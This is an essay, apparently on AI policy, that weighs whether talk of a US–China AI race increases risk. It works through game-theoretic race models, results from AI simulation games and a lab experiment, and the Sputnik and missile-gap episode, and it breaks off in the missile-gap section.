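# Whether Talk of an AI Race Adds to the Risk, and the Go Matches of 2016 and 2017 as a Case

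## The claim that talk of a race adds to the risk

Politicians, company heads and journalists often describe AI development as a race, usually between the United States and China and sometimes between firms. Some AI policy researchers argue that this description itself adds to the risk, because when people believe a rival may beat them, they hurry, take less care over safety and cooperate less, and the rival may then do the same.

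In 2024, California legislators were considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to test their powerful models for safety before release. Some opponents argued against it by invoking a race with China. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". If that argument works, it does so by making time spent on testing look like an advantage given to a competitor, regardless of whether the tests would find faults.

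From here on, "race framing" means describing AI development as a contest with a winner and a loser, in which coming second is a serious defeat.

### Competition, race and arms race

Rivals can compete for decades without racing. In *AGI*, a talk on racing and cooperating, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) listed what people were then calling AI races: national strategies, the hunt for research talent, business applications and emerging markets. Most of these have no finish line. Several competitors can do well at once, one that is behind this year may lead the next, and none of them needs to have a military purpose.

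Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, objected that the word "race" suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser, and even a decisive edge for the winner. People who think AI has a finish line usually place it at AGI (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) or at superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them). They argue that whoever gets there first could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough to dominate the world. A superintelligent system might cripple an enemy's military command by cyberattack, or improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up.

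Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who doubts this. Wang thinks Chinese laboratories are behind American ones, but not by years, so they would probably follow soon after if an American laboratory reached superintelligence. Unless superintelligence gave the United States a decisive advantage immediately, the country could not keep it to itself, just as it could not keep the atomic bomb to itself. The Austrian institute oiip disagrees and calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the two superpowers, though not for everyone else.

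In an arms race, two or more states build up military strength, each in response to the other. It can go on for a generation without a finish line or a winner, but it does need weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) argued that AI did not fit this description because it was not a strategic weapon and would, for the foreseeable future, make only small improvements to existing equipment such as drones. Seven years later, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who now fear that advanced AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat any such attempt. The military stakes are therefore in dispute, and anyone who calls the sale of chatbots an arms race takes a side without arguing for it.

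### What the talk does, and what a race does

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, by two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), gave the claim its usual form. They wrote it in November 2017, four months after China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, and it shared a best paper award at one of the main conferences on AI and ethics. Importantly, they treated the race narrative and an actual race as separate sources of risk. The dangers they had in mind were corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also asked what researchers could do about these dangers, and looked for alternatives to the race narrative that would encourage collaboration.

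They wrote that the rhetoric also reflected real changes, as research groups competed for a small pool of talented people and states such as China announced that they meant to lead.

Once the talk and the race are apart, there are three situations to consider, and they call for different evidence.

Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it changes what people are willing to regulate in their own country. Chatham House (2023) warned that a race-like posture could lead states to side-step ethical rules whenever an advantage seemed urgent enough, or to value those rules only as a means of getting ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that the "arms race frame" holds back regulation inside the United States and reduces international initiatives to statements of principle. This can happen without the rival doing anything or even knowing about the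 talk. According to a *New Yorker* report repeated by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

If a rival hears talk of a race and believes it, the rival may respond by racing, and the talk will have helped to start the race it described. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued, in an essay that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, that the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction, since a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. People disagree about whether the evidence shows that China is trying. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes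 hold.

In the remaining situation, a race is already under way, and talk of one matters much less. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in such a race for the United States. A rival might win. War might become more likely, because military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis and makes the balance of power hard to judge. And everyone might lose control of the AI, because a race leaves less time and money for work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Racing also encourages secrecy, so outsiders learn less about what is going wrong.

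The remedies differ too. If there is only talk of a race, changing how people talk would be enough. Once two states are really racing, changing the language used in Washington would not stop either of them, and they would need an agreement that each could verify.

### From a demonstration to a decision

The usual account of how talk of a race would reduce safety begins with a milestone demonstration. This is a public event or release that shows an AI system doing something that no system could do before, or that people had thought a particular rival could not do. The victories of the program AlphaGo at the board game Go in 2016 and 2017 are one example.

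Such an event shows rivals that the thing is possible and that somebody else has done it. This matters more in AI than it would with missiles or aircraft, which a spy satellite can count. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is hard to count and that our assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. With so little other evidence, one vivid public success can change opinion a lot.

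A government that watches a foreign program win at a board game could see the win as a scientific result, an advertisement, or a reason to invite the engineers to a conference. Talk of a race presents it instead as a sign that the other country is ahead and that being behind is dangerous. The claim that such talk adds to the risk depends on whether it changes how governments interpret these events.

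The resulting decisions concern pace, safety and cooperation. Decisions about pace include a bigger budget or an earlier release date. On safety, *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) uses the researchers Geist and Lohn's notion of a "break-in period" just after AI has made a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. They become rarer with experience, but competition pushes states to deploy before the period is over. If that is right, a demonstration sets off the hurry just when mistakes are most likely. A state is also less willing to cooperate once it sees the other party as an opponent about to win.

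An older idea, the security dilemma, explains why the process might reinforce itself. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. A country that funds military AI purely as a precaution cannot prove this to its neighbours, so they have to plan for the possibility that it has other motives. Both sides may end up worse off even though neither wanted a fight.

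A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief, false at first, that leads people to act in ways that make it true. The textbook case is a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is failing and all withdraw their money at once. With AI, the claim is that American officials wrongly believe China is racing to build superintelligence, so they start racing, and China sees this and does the same. Grace Werner put this argument to the heads of AI companies in Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. She argued that if China takes the threat of Western domination through AI seriously, it might well act pre-emptively.

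A self-fulfilling prophecy and a security dilemma are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. The prophecy depends on a mistake, so good information early on could stop it. The security dilemma can arise without one, because two governments that understand each other perfectly well may still arm when neither can be sure of the other's intentions next year.

There is at least anecdotal evidence that talk of a race harms cooperation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark at one meeting, but it describes the kind of effect we would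 expect if the claim were true, with one side's words weakening the cautious people on the other.

### The objection that the words only report

Many people think this claim gets cause and effect backwards. Companies compete because the market for AI is enormous, and states compete because they cannot be sure what a hostile power would do with a better system. On this view, engineers would build the same models even if nobody used the word "race". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes nations and corporations that feel they must build and deploy AI quickly to survive; taking part may serve each one's short-term interest even though the result is worse for all. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) identifies two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

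The objection is serious, and a little arithmetic shows what it turns on. Suppose that a country can either race or hold back, and that it puts the probability of its rival's racing at p. Let R be the value to it of both holding back, T of racing alone, P of both racing, and S of holding back while the rival races. Racing is the better choice when

pP + (1 − p)T > pS + (1 − p)R.

If T is greater than R and P is greater than S, each side does best to race whatever the value of p. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in it the objectors would be right, because news about the rival changes nothing. But if R is greater than T, because a country that races alone risks disaster, then racing pays only if p is above (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S)). With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is one third. A speaker who raises a minister's estimate of p from a fifth to a half therefore makes racing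 the sensible choice, even though nothing about the rival has changed. Race framing can also make defeat look worse. If S is −3 instead of 0, the threshold drops to one sixth, and the original estimate of a fifth is enough to make racing pay.

Much depends on which game the players are in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then dispute it, arguing that racing increases several risks to the racer and makes opponents more likely to race too. AI Impacts, a research group, draws a related distinction between situations where the incentives really have the structure of a race and those where people are merely racing. Only the former could justify moving fast despite great harm to others, or giving up on coordination because the other players supposedly won't change course.

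The objection seems to me stronger for firms than for states. A company that ships late loses customers whether or not anyone calls the contest a race, and Ó hÉigeartaigh himself concludes that the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. The rewards are vaguer for governments, and their beliefs about each other can matter more.

The evidence for the claim is also thinner than the number of people making it suggests. They may all be right, but their views are not independent. Ó hÉigeartaigh is an author of the 2018 paper and of the later essay, and he co-wrote the study that much of the Transformer article relies on. Rendall and colleagues rely on him for their judgement of who promotes the narrative.

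### The view that naming a race does good

Some people use race language on purpose and think that it helps. The Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy* argues that Britain must do even more in the race to lead in AI, so that autocracies do not gain a significant advantage. Alarm does seem to increase funding, or at least to coincide with increases. By Transformer's figures, the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while contractors were warning about China. Some races are also real, and keeping quiet about the race for the atomic bomb would have made nobody safer. Roggeveen, despite his doubts about the metaphor, grants that the Second World War would have gone differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first.

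There is also a safety argument for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in 2024 that the United States compete hard for a healthy lead, so that it could use part of that lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes a government that wants to use the lead this way and a China that does not attack first. I also think the plan conflicts with the language used to promote it. A leader has to feel comfortable enough to slow down at the critical moment, but by then the public will have heard for years that slowing down means losing.

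### What to ask of each case

A burst of activity after a frightening demonstration may not be evidence for the claim, even if it looks like proof. Five questions help to judge whether it is.

1. What had begun before the demonstration? The Biden administration imposed broad controls on the export of advanced chips to China in October 2022. ChatGPT appeared a month later, and anybody who remembers the two together could easily get the order wrong.
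2. Who responded, and how fast? A national plan takes months to draft, so one that appears within days must have been in a drawer already. It also matters whether the people who hurried were the ones who had the power to decide.
3. What happened to safety work? More spending is not enough. The claim predicts shorter tests, weaker rules or earlier releases.
4. What happened to cooperation? Talks may have stopped and information dried up, but a fright can also bring rivals to the table, and that would count against the claim.
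5. What else could explain the response? Profit, an election, a technique that was about to work anyway and a lobbyist with a bill to kill are all candidates. So is plain reverse causation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats rhetoric both as something that influences behaviour and as a barometer of opinion, and a barometer falls before a storm without causing it.

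## What models and simulation games say about racing and safety

Even a laboratory in a hurry usually does some safety work, but the inequality in the previous section treats racing as a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety work a laboratory in a race would do. The paper came out as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Several later models of AI races start from it.

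### A race in which safety costs speed

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets its capability, c, by chance, with every value from 0 to a maximum, μ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4.

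After that, only the winner's safety counts. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team whose own AI works gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everybody 0. A team that loses to a rival whose AI works gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much worse a team rates a rival's safe victory than its own. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

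Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, as each team cuts back slightly on safety in response to the others.

### How much safety a lead pays for

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the front runner has a lead of Δ and chooses safety s. If the runner-up stays behind, the front runner's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up's expected payoff is s(1 − e). To overtake, the runner-up must make up the whole lead by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins the race, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ.

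Undercutting pays when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

So, by Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the front runner can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e before the runner-up gains by undercutting it. More safety would lose it the race, and less would add risk for no benefit. If Δ/e is more than 1, the front runner can be completely safe. With a lead of 0.3, the formula gives the following results.

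| Enmity e | Front runner's safety | Chance of disaster | Runner-up's payoff if it stays behind | Runner-up's payoff if it undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The last two columns match because the front runner chooses the safety level at which the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting it. If the front runner chose 0.8 instead of 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5, the runner-up would undercut it, because that would give the runner-up 0.5, compared with 0.4 for staying behind.

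The formula also makes precise the policy argument that a lead gives time for safety, since a longer lead allows more precautions. But a lead of 0.3 allows complete safety when enmity is low and less than a third of that when enmity is at its highest.

### Where the talk and the demonstration come in

If people believe race framing, enmity goes up and the model predicts less safety. In the table, a rise in enmity from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 40%. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss rhetoric, but they think people can reduce enmity, for instance by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

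In the published model, every team has the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the runner-up's, because the runner-up decides whether to undercut the front runner on safety. So if the United States is ahead, American talk of a race would reduce American safety only indirectly. It might make China more afraid of losing, or convince American developers that China is desperate to win, whether or not that is true. Suppose the runner-up's real enmity is 0.3 and the front runner wrongly believes it is 1. The front runner then cuts its safety from 1 to 0.3 and takes a 70% chance of disaster to prevent a challenge that would not have come. This example goes beyond the model, in which every team knows the level of enmity, but it is close to what critics of race framing fear.

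A milestone demonstration changes people's beliefs about Δ, the other half of the formula. If a front runner believes its lead is 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, it can be completely safe. If the rival then demonstrates a system that puts the real lead at 0.1, the front runner's best safety level drops to 0.2. A demonstration can also increase safety. If it shows that the front runner is further ahead than anybody thought, the runner-up has less reason to undercut it on safety, and the front runner can take more care. In the model, a surprise is therefore bad for safety if it makes the race look closer or losing look worse.

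### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings. In the first, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. In 2013 they thought AI research was close to this setting, because laboratories knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, every team knows the capabilities of all the teams.

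Teams that know nothing all choose the same level of safety, μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Each team has an equal chance of winning, so by cutting safety it risks spoiling a victory that it may well get anyway.

A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team can hope to win only by taking more risk. With two teams and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of half its capability.

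When everyone knows everything, the lead decides, as in the derivation above. Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
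| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. The paper's abstract goes further and claims that danger increases the more teams know about each other. The body of the paper qualifies that claim. In the third and fourth rows, where enmity is moderate and capability counts for little compared with cutting corners, two teams that can see each other are safer than two that can't.

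The switch happens because the danger arises from different chance outcomes in the two cases. If teams know only their own capability, a winner can be reckless only if it is weak, which requires every team to have drawn a low capability. If they know everyone's, the winner will be reckless whenever the top two teams are close, however strong they are. As μ grows, the teams become very unlikely to all be weak, but the top two are still close fairly often.

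More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. When teams know each other's capabilities and μ and e both equal 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 67% to 83%, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because a larger field then makes it less likely that a weak team wins by taking risks.

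### When the faster team can still lose

In this model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and a laboratory that is slightly ahead in January may not be the one that makes the discovery. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added that luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

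exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. For a state that is ahead by 0.1, the probability of winning is 52% when m is 1, 62% when m is 5 and over 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the result for public information approaches the earlier formula, min(1, Δ/e).

Decisiveness usually increases the danger. If cutting corners barely improves the chance of winning, few states will do it, but if the smallest advantage decides the race, almost any sacrifice of safety looks worthwhile. Decisiveness also changes the finding about information. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than states knowing only their own when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. In a less decisive race, a state that sees it is far behind tends to stop competing, and this outweighs the harm done when two states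 discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, or in a new field, and more decisive near the end.

Race framing could reduce safety even if it did not change enmity, because the belief that every month counts is a belief about m. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress may add to the risk needlessly. Their example was the excitement over large language models, which they contrasted with expert forecasts that human-level AI was decades away. Language models then improved much faster than such forecasts implied, which weakens their example. The warning still holds, but in 2023 it was hard to tell hype from a good forecast.

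They also separate two reasons why enmity might be high. Two states may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing to almost anyone would be dangerous. A slightly better fighter jet, for example, wouldn't justify a reckless programme even against an old enemy. Politicians who talk of a race with China for world-changing AI raise both at once.

An extension of the model seems closer to AI than the original. In the original, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster, but a laboratory that comes second may also build and release something dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well, and all the states take less care, because each bears the burden of its own precautions while a rival gets part of the benefit. If states don't know their capabilities, enmity is 0.9, and the winner's and loser's safety count equally, each state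 chooses 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's safety mattered.

The historical evidence in the article is suggestive at best. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was far narrower, and the United States began to spend heavily. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race that became more decisive and therefore more reckless. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would explain the spending even if the race had not become more decisive. The article also cites South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race, although its neighbours might not have raced in any case.

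### Laggards with something to gain

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a wide gap between competitors can be more dangerous than a narrow one, whereas in the models so far a wide gap is safer. Their finding comes from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the draft that borrows the idea of a break-in period.

In one model, two states race over many rounds to develop a technology. They learn about it at random speeds, passing through three levels of knowledge, and at the top level the technology is perfectly safe. In each round a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use an older version that it understands better. The winner gets a payoff of 0 and the loser gets −e, but if there is a disaster, both get −1.

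A laggard that acts now has to use a technology it has barely mastered. If it waits and catches up, it can get the same performance at a lower risk, because what is now its newest technology will by then be an older, safer one. When enmity is low, or its technology is too weak to win with, the laggard waits. When enmity is high and its technology might work, it gambles, and the leader may then hurry too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. In that case, the world becomes safer if the laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues call states that gamble in this way "capable but frustrated laggards" and compare them to runners who are too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cutting a corner.

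A demonstration could therefore do harm in another way. A public success by the leader could make a patient rival desperate by showing it that it is behind but still has a chance. In the original model, the same news would improve safety because it reveals a bigger lead. To predict the effect of a demonstration, we need to know how the losing side rates its chances and how much it hates losing.

Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, a laggard won't use its best version while each use carries more than about a 17% chance of disaster. If engineers reduce the risk to just below that figure, the laggard starts using it, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Larger safety improvements do lower the overall chance. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until these reduce the risk substantially.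 That is an uncomfortable conclusion to draw from a preliminary model, which also implies that small improvements are more likely to help at high enmity, when states would use the dangerous version anyway.

A related model, *The IAEA Solution*, describes a possible way out of the race. The leader shares other technical discoveries with the laggard, and in exchange the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. Under some conditions both sides do better by keeping this pact, so it needs no outside enforcement. When the rewards for being ahead are high, however, whether the pact works depends on how far ahead the leader is.

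### What the equations take for granted

All of these models assume a race with a fixed number of racers, none of whom decides whether to enter. The models therefore can't be used to determine whether the United States and China are racing, or whether talk made them start, and anyone who cites them as evidence of a race is assuming what is in dispute.

Enmity is also an input to the models, which show what happens to safety if e goes up, but not whether a speech, a headline or a defeat at a board game would raise it. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise take decisiveness as given and assume that both sides know it, though they point out that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive.

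The models also assume that safety work always slows development. This is reasonable for a long testing programme that delays a release, but less so for work that also makes a product more reliable, which a company might do faster under competition because customers want reliability. If much safety work is of this second kind, racing does less damage than the models predict.

The numbers have no real-world units either. Nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing on the model's scale. The tables show the direction of an effect and what it depends on, but a 40% chance of disaster in them is not a forecast.

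### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

These models leave out bluffing, theft and panic, all of which occur when people play a game. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about the future of AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report what three of them learned from running 43 games of it. The games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and totaled almost 200 hours of play.

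Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Most games had 8 to 12 players. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty offer or a cyberattack, without knowing what the others will do. It also divides its research effort among the projects on a "technology tree", where early advances open up later ones. The tree leads up to AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams can keep their research secret. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, the facilitator checks whether it is safe, usually with a roll of the dice.

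The companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves. Those aiming for the most advanced AI either ignored safety until the end or tried to get governments to share the cost. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many players knew and cared about AI risk.

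Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games" the runner-up attacked the front runner to stop it from finishing. For example, China and Tencent might find out that Alphabet was close and launch a joint cyber operation to halt the project or steal the result. The facilitators think players felt justified because, without a treaty protecting their independence, a rival's success looked like the end of their own state. None of the models allows behaviour this extreme, since a laggard in them can only cut its own safety.

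Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Still, someone pushed for safety in almost every game, and games tended to end better when players paused development before reaching the most advanced systems.

The facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this could bias their findings. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. They give few counts, so we can't turn "quite a few" into a rate. The players were mostly educated Europeans and North Americans guessing how Chinese officials would behave.

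A bigger problem for this question is that the game is a race by design. Teams have victory conditions, and the designers made AI progress faster than they expected in reality. They also set up the game so that companies would outrun governments that didn't act early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues show how people behave once they accept that they are in a race. They didn't run a version with the same technology and a different story, so the games can't show whether the race story made the players reckless.

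### Experiments with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested racing under more controlled conditions in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants played in pairs, each choosing between Safe and Unsafe development every round. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, but each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

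The experimenters set the highest risk a player could build up at 10%, 60% or 90%. They had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For players who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 in the fullest regression. This resembles the small steps that Armstrong and colleagues imagined, with each side cutting safety in response to the other.

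The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the regression left out players' first choices. For a player who had just played Unsafe against an opponent who had played Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Players also got ahead or fell behind through their own choices rather than by random assignment, so a reckless player and one under pressure can look the same in the data.

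Everyone in the experiment played the same competitive game. To test race framing, experimenters would have to keep the payoffs the same and change only the words. Half the participants would hear about a rival and a finish line, and the other half about two laboratories working on similar projects. If the first group played Unsafe more often, the words would be the cause. A limited search found no such experiment with students, engineers or officials.

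## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Nobody has run that experiment, but the American reaction to Sputnik allows a rougher test, because declassified files show both what Americans believed about Soviet missiles and what the Soviet Union actually had. The phrase "Sputnik moment" also comes from this episode. It means a rival's public success that convinces a country it is behind and must catch up. Commentators later applied it to AlphaGo's victories and to the Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1.

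### What Eisenhower already knew

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It was a metal sphere that weighed about 84 kilograms, according to NASA, and it did little except send out a radio signal. The rocket mattered more because Soviet engineers had developed it as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Moscow had announced a successful test of the missile in August.

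Sputnik surprised the public but not President Eisenhower's administration. Ryan and Keeley (2017) reviewed American intelligence warnings in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* and write that officials knew a Soviet satellite would probably reach orbit by the end of 1957. According to National Security Council minutes (1957), CIA director Allen Dulles told the president six days after the launch that it "had not come as a surprise".

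The United States was second to launch a satellite partly because its government had chosen not to compete. The country had its own satellite programme, Vanguard, but Donald Quarles of the Defense Department told the council that being first had never been a major objective. Vanguard used separate rockets so that it would not slow work on missiles. The Army had its own rocket, the Redstone, but according to the National Archives' *Eisenhower Sputnik Conference Memo*, the Defense Department gave priority to the Navy's untested Vanguard and did not let the Army launch satellites.

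Quarles saw an advantage in Sputnik. It had flown over almost every country without a protest, which helped to establish that satellites could cross borders freely. The United States wanted that freedom for the spy satellites it planned to launch.

The council then argued about whether to treat the contest with the Soviet Union as a race. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, did not want American scientists drawn "into a race to accomplish everything before the Russians do". Arthur Larson, who ran the government's information agency, wondered whether the country should plan to be first at something big, such as a manned satellite or a trip to the moon. Eisenhower agreed with Bronk. He told everyone to say that the country had a good plan and would stick to it.

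The Soviets had offered to carry American instruments on one of their satellites. Quarles wanted a good reason to refuse, because the American instruments were better and the Soviets would gain more from the deal. Ordinary secrecy explains his reluctance to cooperate at least as well as fear of losing a race does.

### The alarm

According to NASA, public alarm took several days to build while politicians and journalists worked out what Sputnik meant for national security. On 9 October Eisenhower told reporters that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air". The Harvard Crimson's *Satellite Maintains Steady Course* (1957) reported him as saying that Sputnik had not increased his concern about national security by one iota. Many people thought he was out of touch. Senator Richard Russell, a Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon".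 Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had started planning a public investigation on the night of the launch. A month later the Soviets put a dog into orbit, in a payload six times as heavy as the first satellite.

Eisenhower partly yielded to the alarm in private. The day before he played down Sputnik, he asked for the Army to prepare a Jupiter-C rocket, a version of the Redstone, to launch a satellite. The Army already had the rocket, and the alarm got it permission to use it. The order took a month to arrive, and the Army put Explorer I into orbit less than three months later.

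On 7 November 1957 a panel first chaired by Rowan Gaither gave Eisenhower a secret report on how well the country could survive a nuclear attack. He had asked for the study that spring, before Sputnik, originally to look at civil defence. The panel warned that Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground by 1959. It recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, much of it on fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of the shelter plan, but the report's main findings soon leaked to the newspapers.

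### Five hundred missiles

In November 1957 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States expected to have 65 by 1961. This supposed Soviet advantage became known as the "missile gap".

The figure of 500 came from an earlier scare about bombers. The journalist Fred Kaplan explains its origin in a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the affair. Air Force analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American targets, calculated that this would take about 500 bombers, and expected the Soviets to build them. CIA analysts then looked at photographs of the bombers' tail numbers and saw some ending in 20 to 24 and in 30 to 34, but none ending in 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory was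 building planes in batches of five, not ten as the forecast had assumed.

The Soviets launched Sputnik during this dispute. The analysts dropped the bomber forecast, but by Kaplan's account the Air Force essentially kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The missing bombers might have made the analysts doubt that the Soviets were preparing to destroy American forces as soon as possible. After Sputnik, they could keep that assumption and suppose that the Soviets had merely switched weapons.

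They had little evidence of a large missile force. By August 1958 the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs. Convair, the American company that made the Atlas missile, estimated that a missile needed at least twenty tests. But in February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts at first believed him.

The table compares the forecasts in an estimate the agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers analysts later found. The figures come from a CIA history that Bird and Bird also reprint.

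| Date | Actual launchers | Intelligence agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies disagreed more sharply in their next estimate, that August. The Air Force forecast 200 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Even the lowest forecast was more than ten times the actual number.

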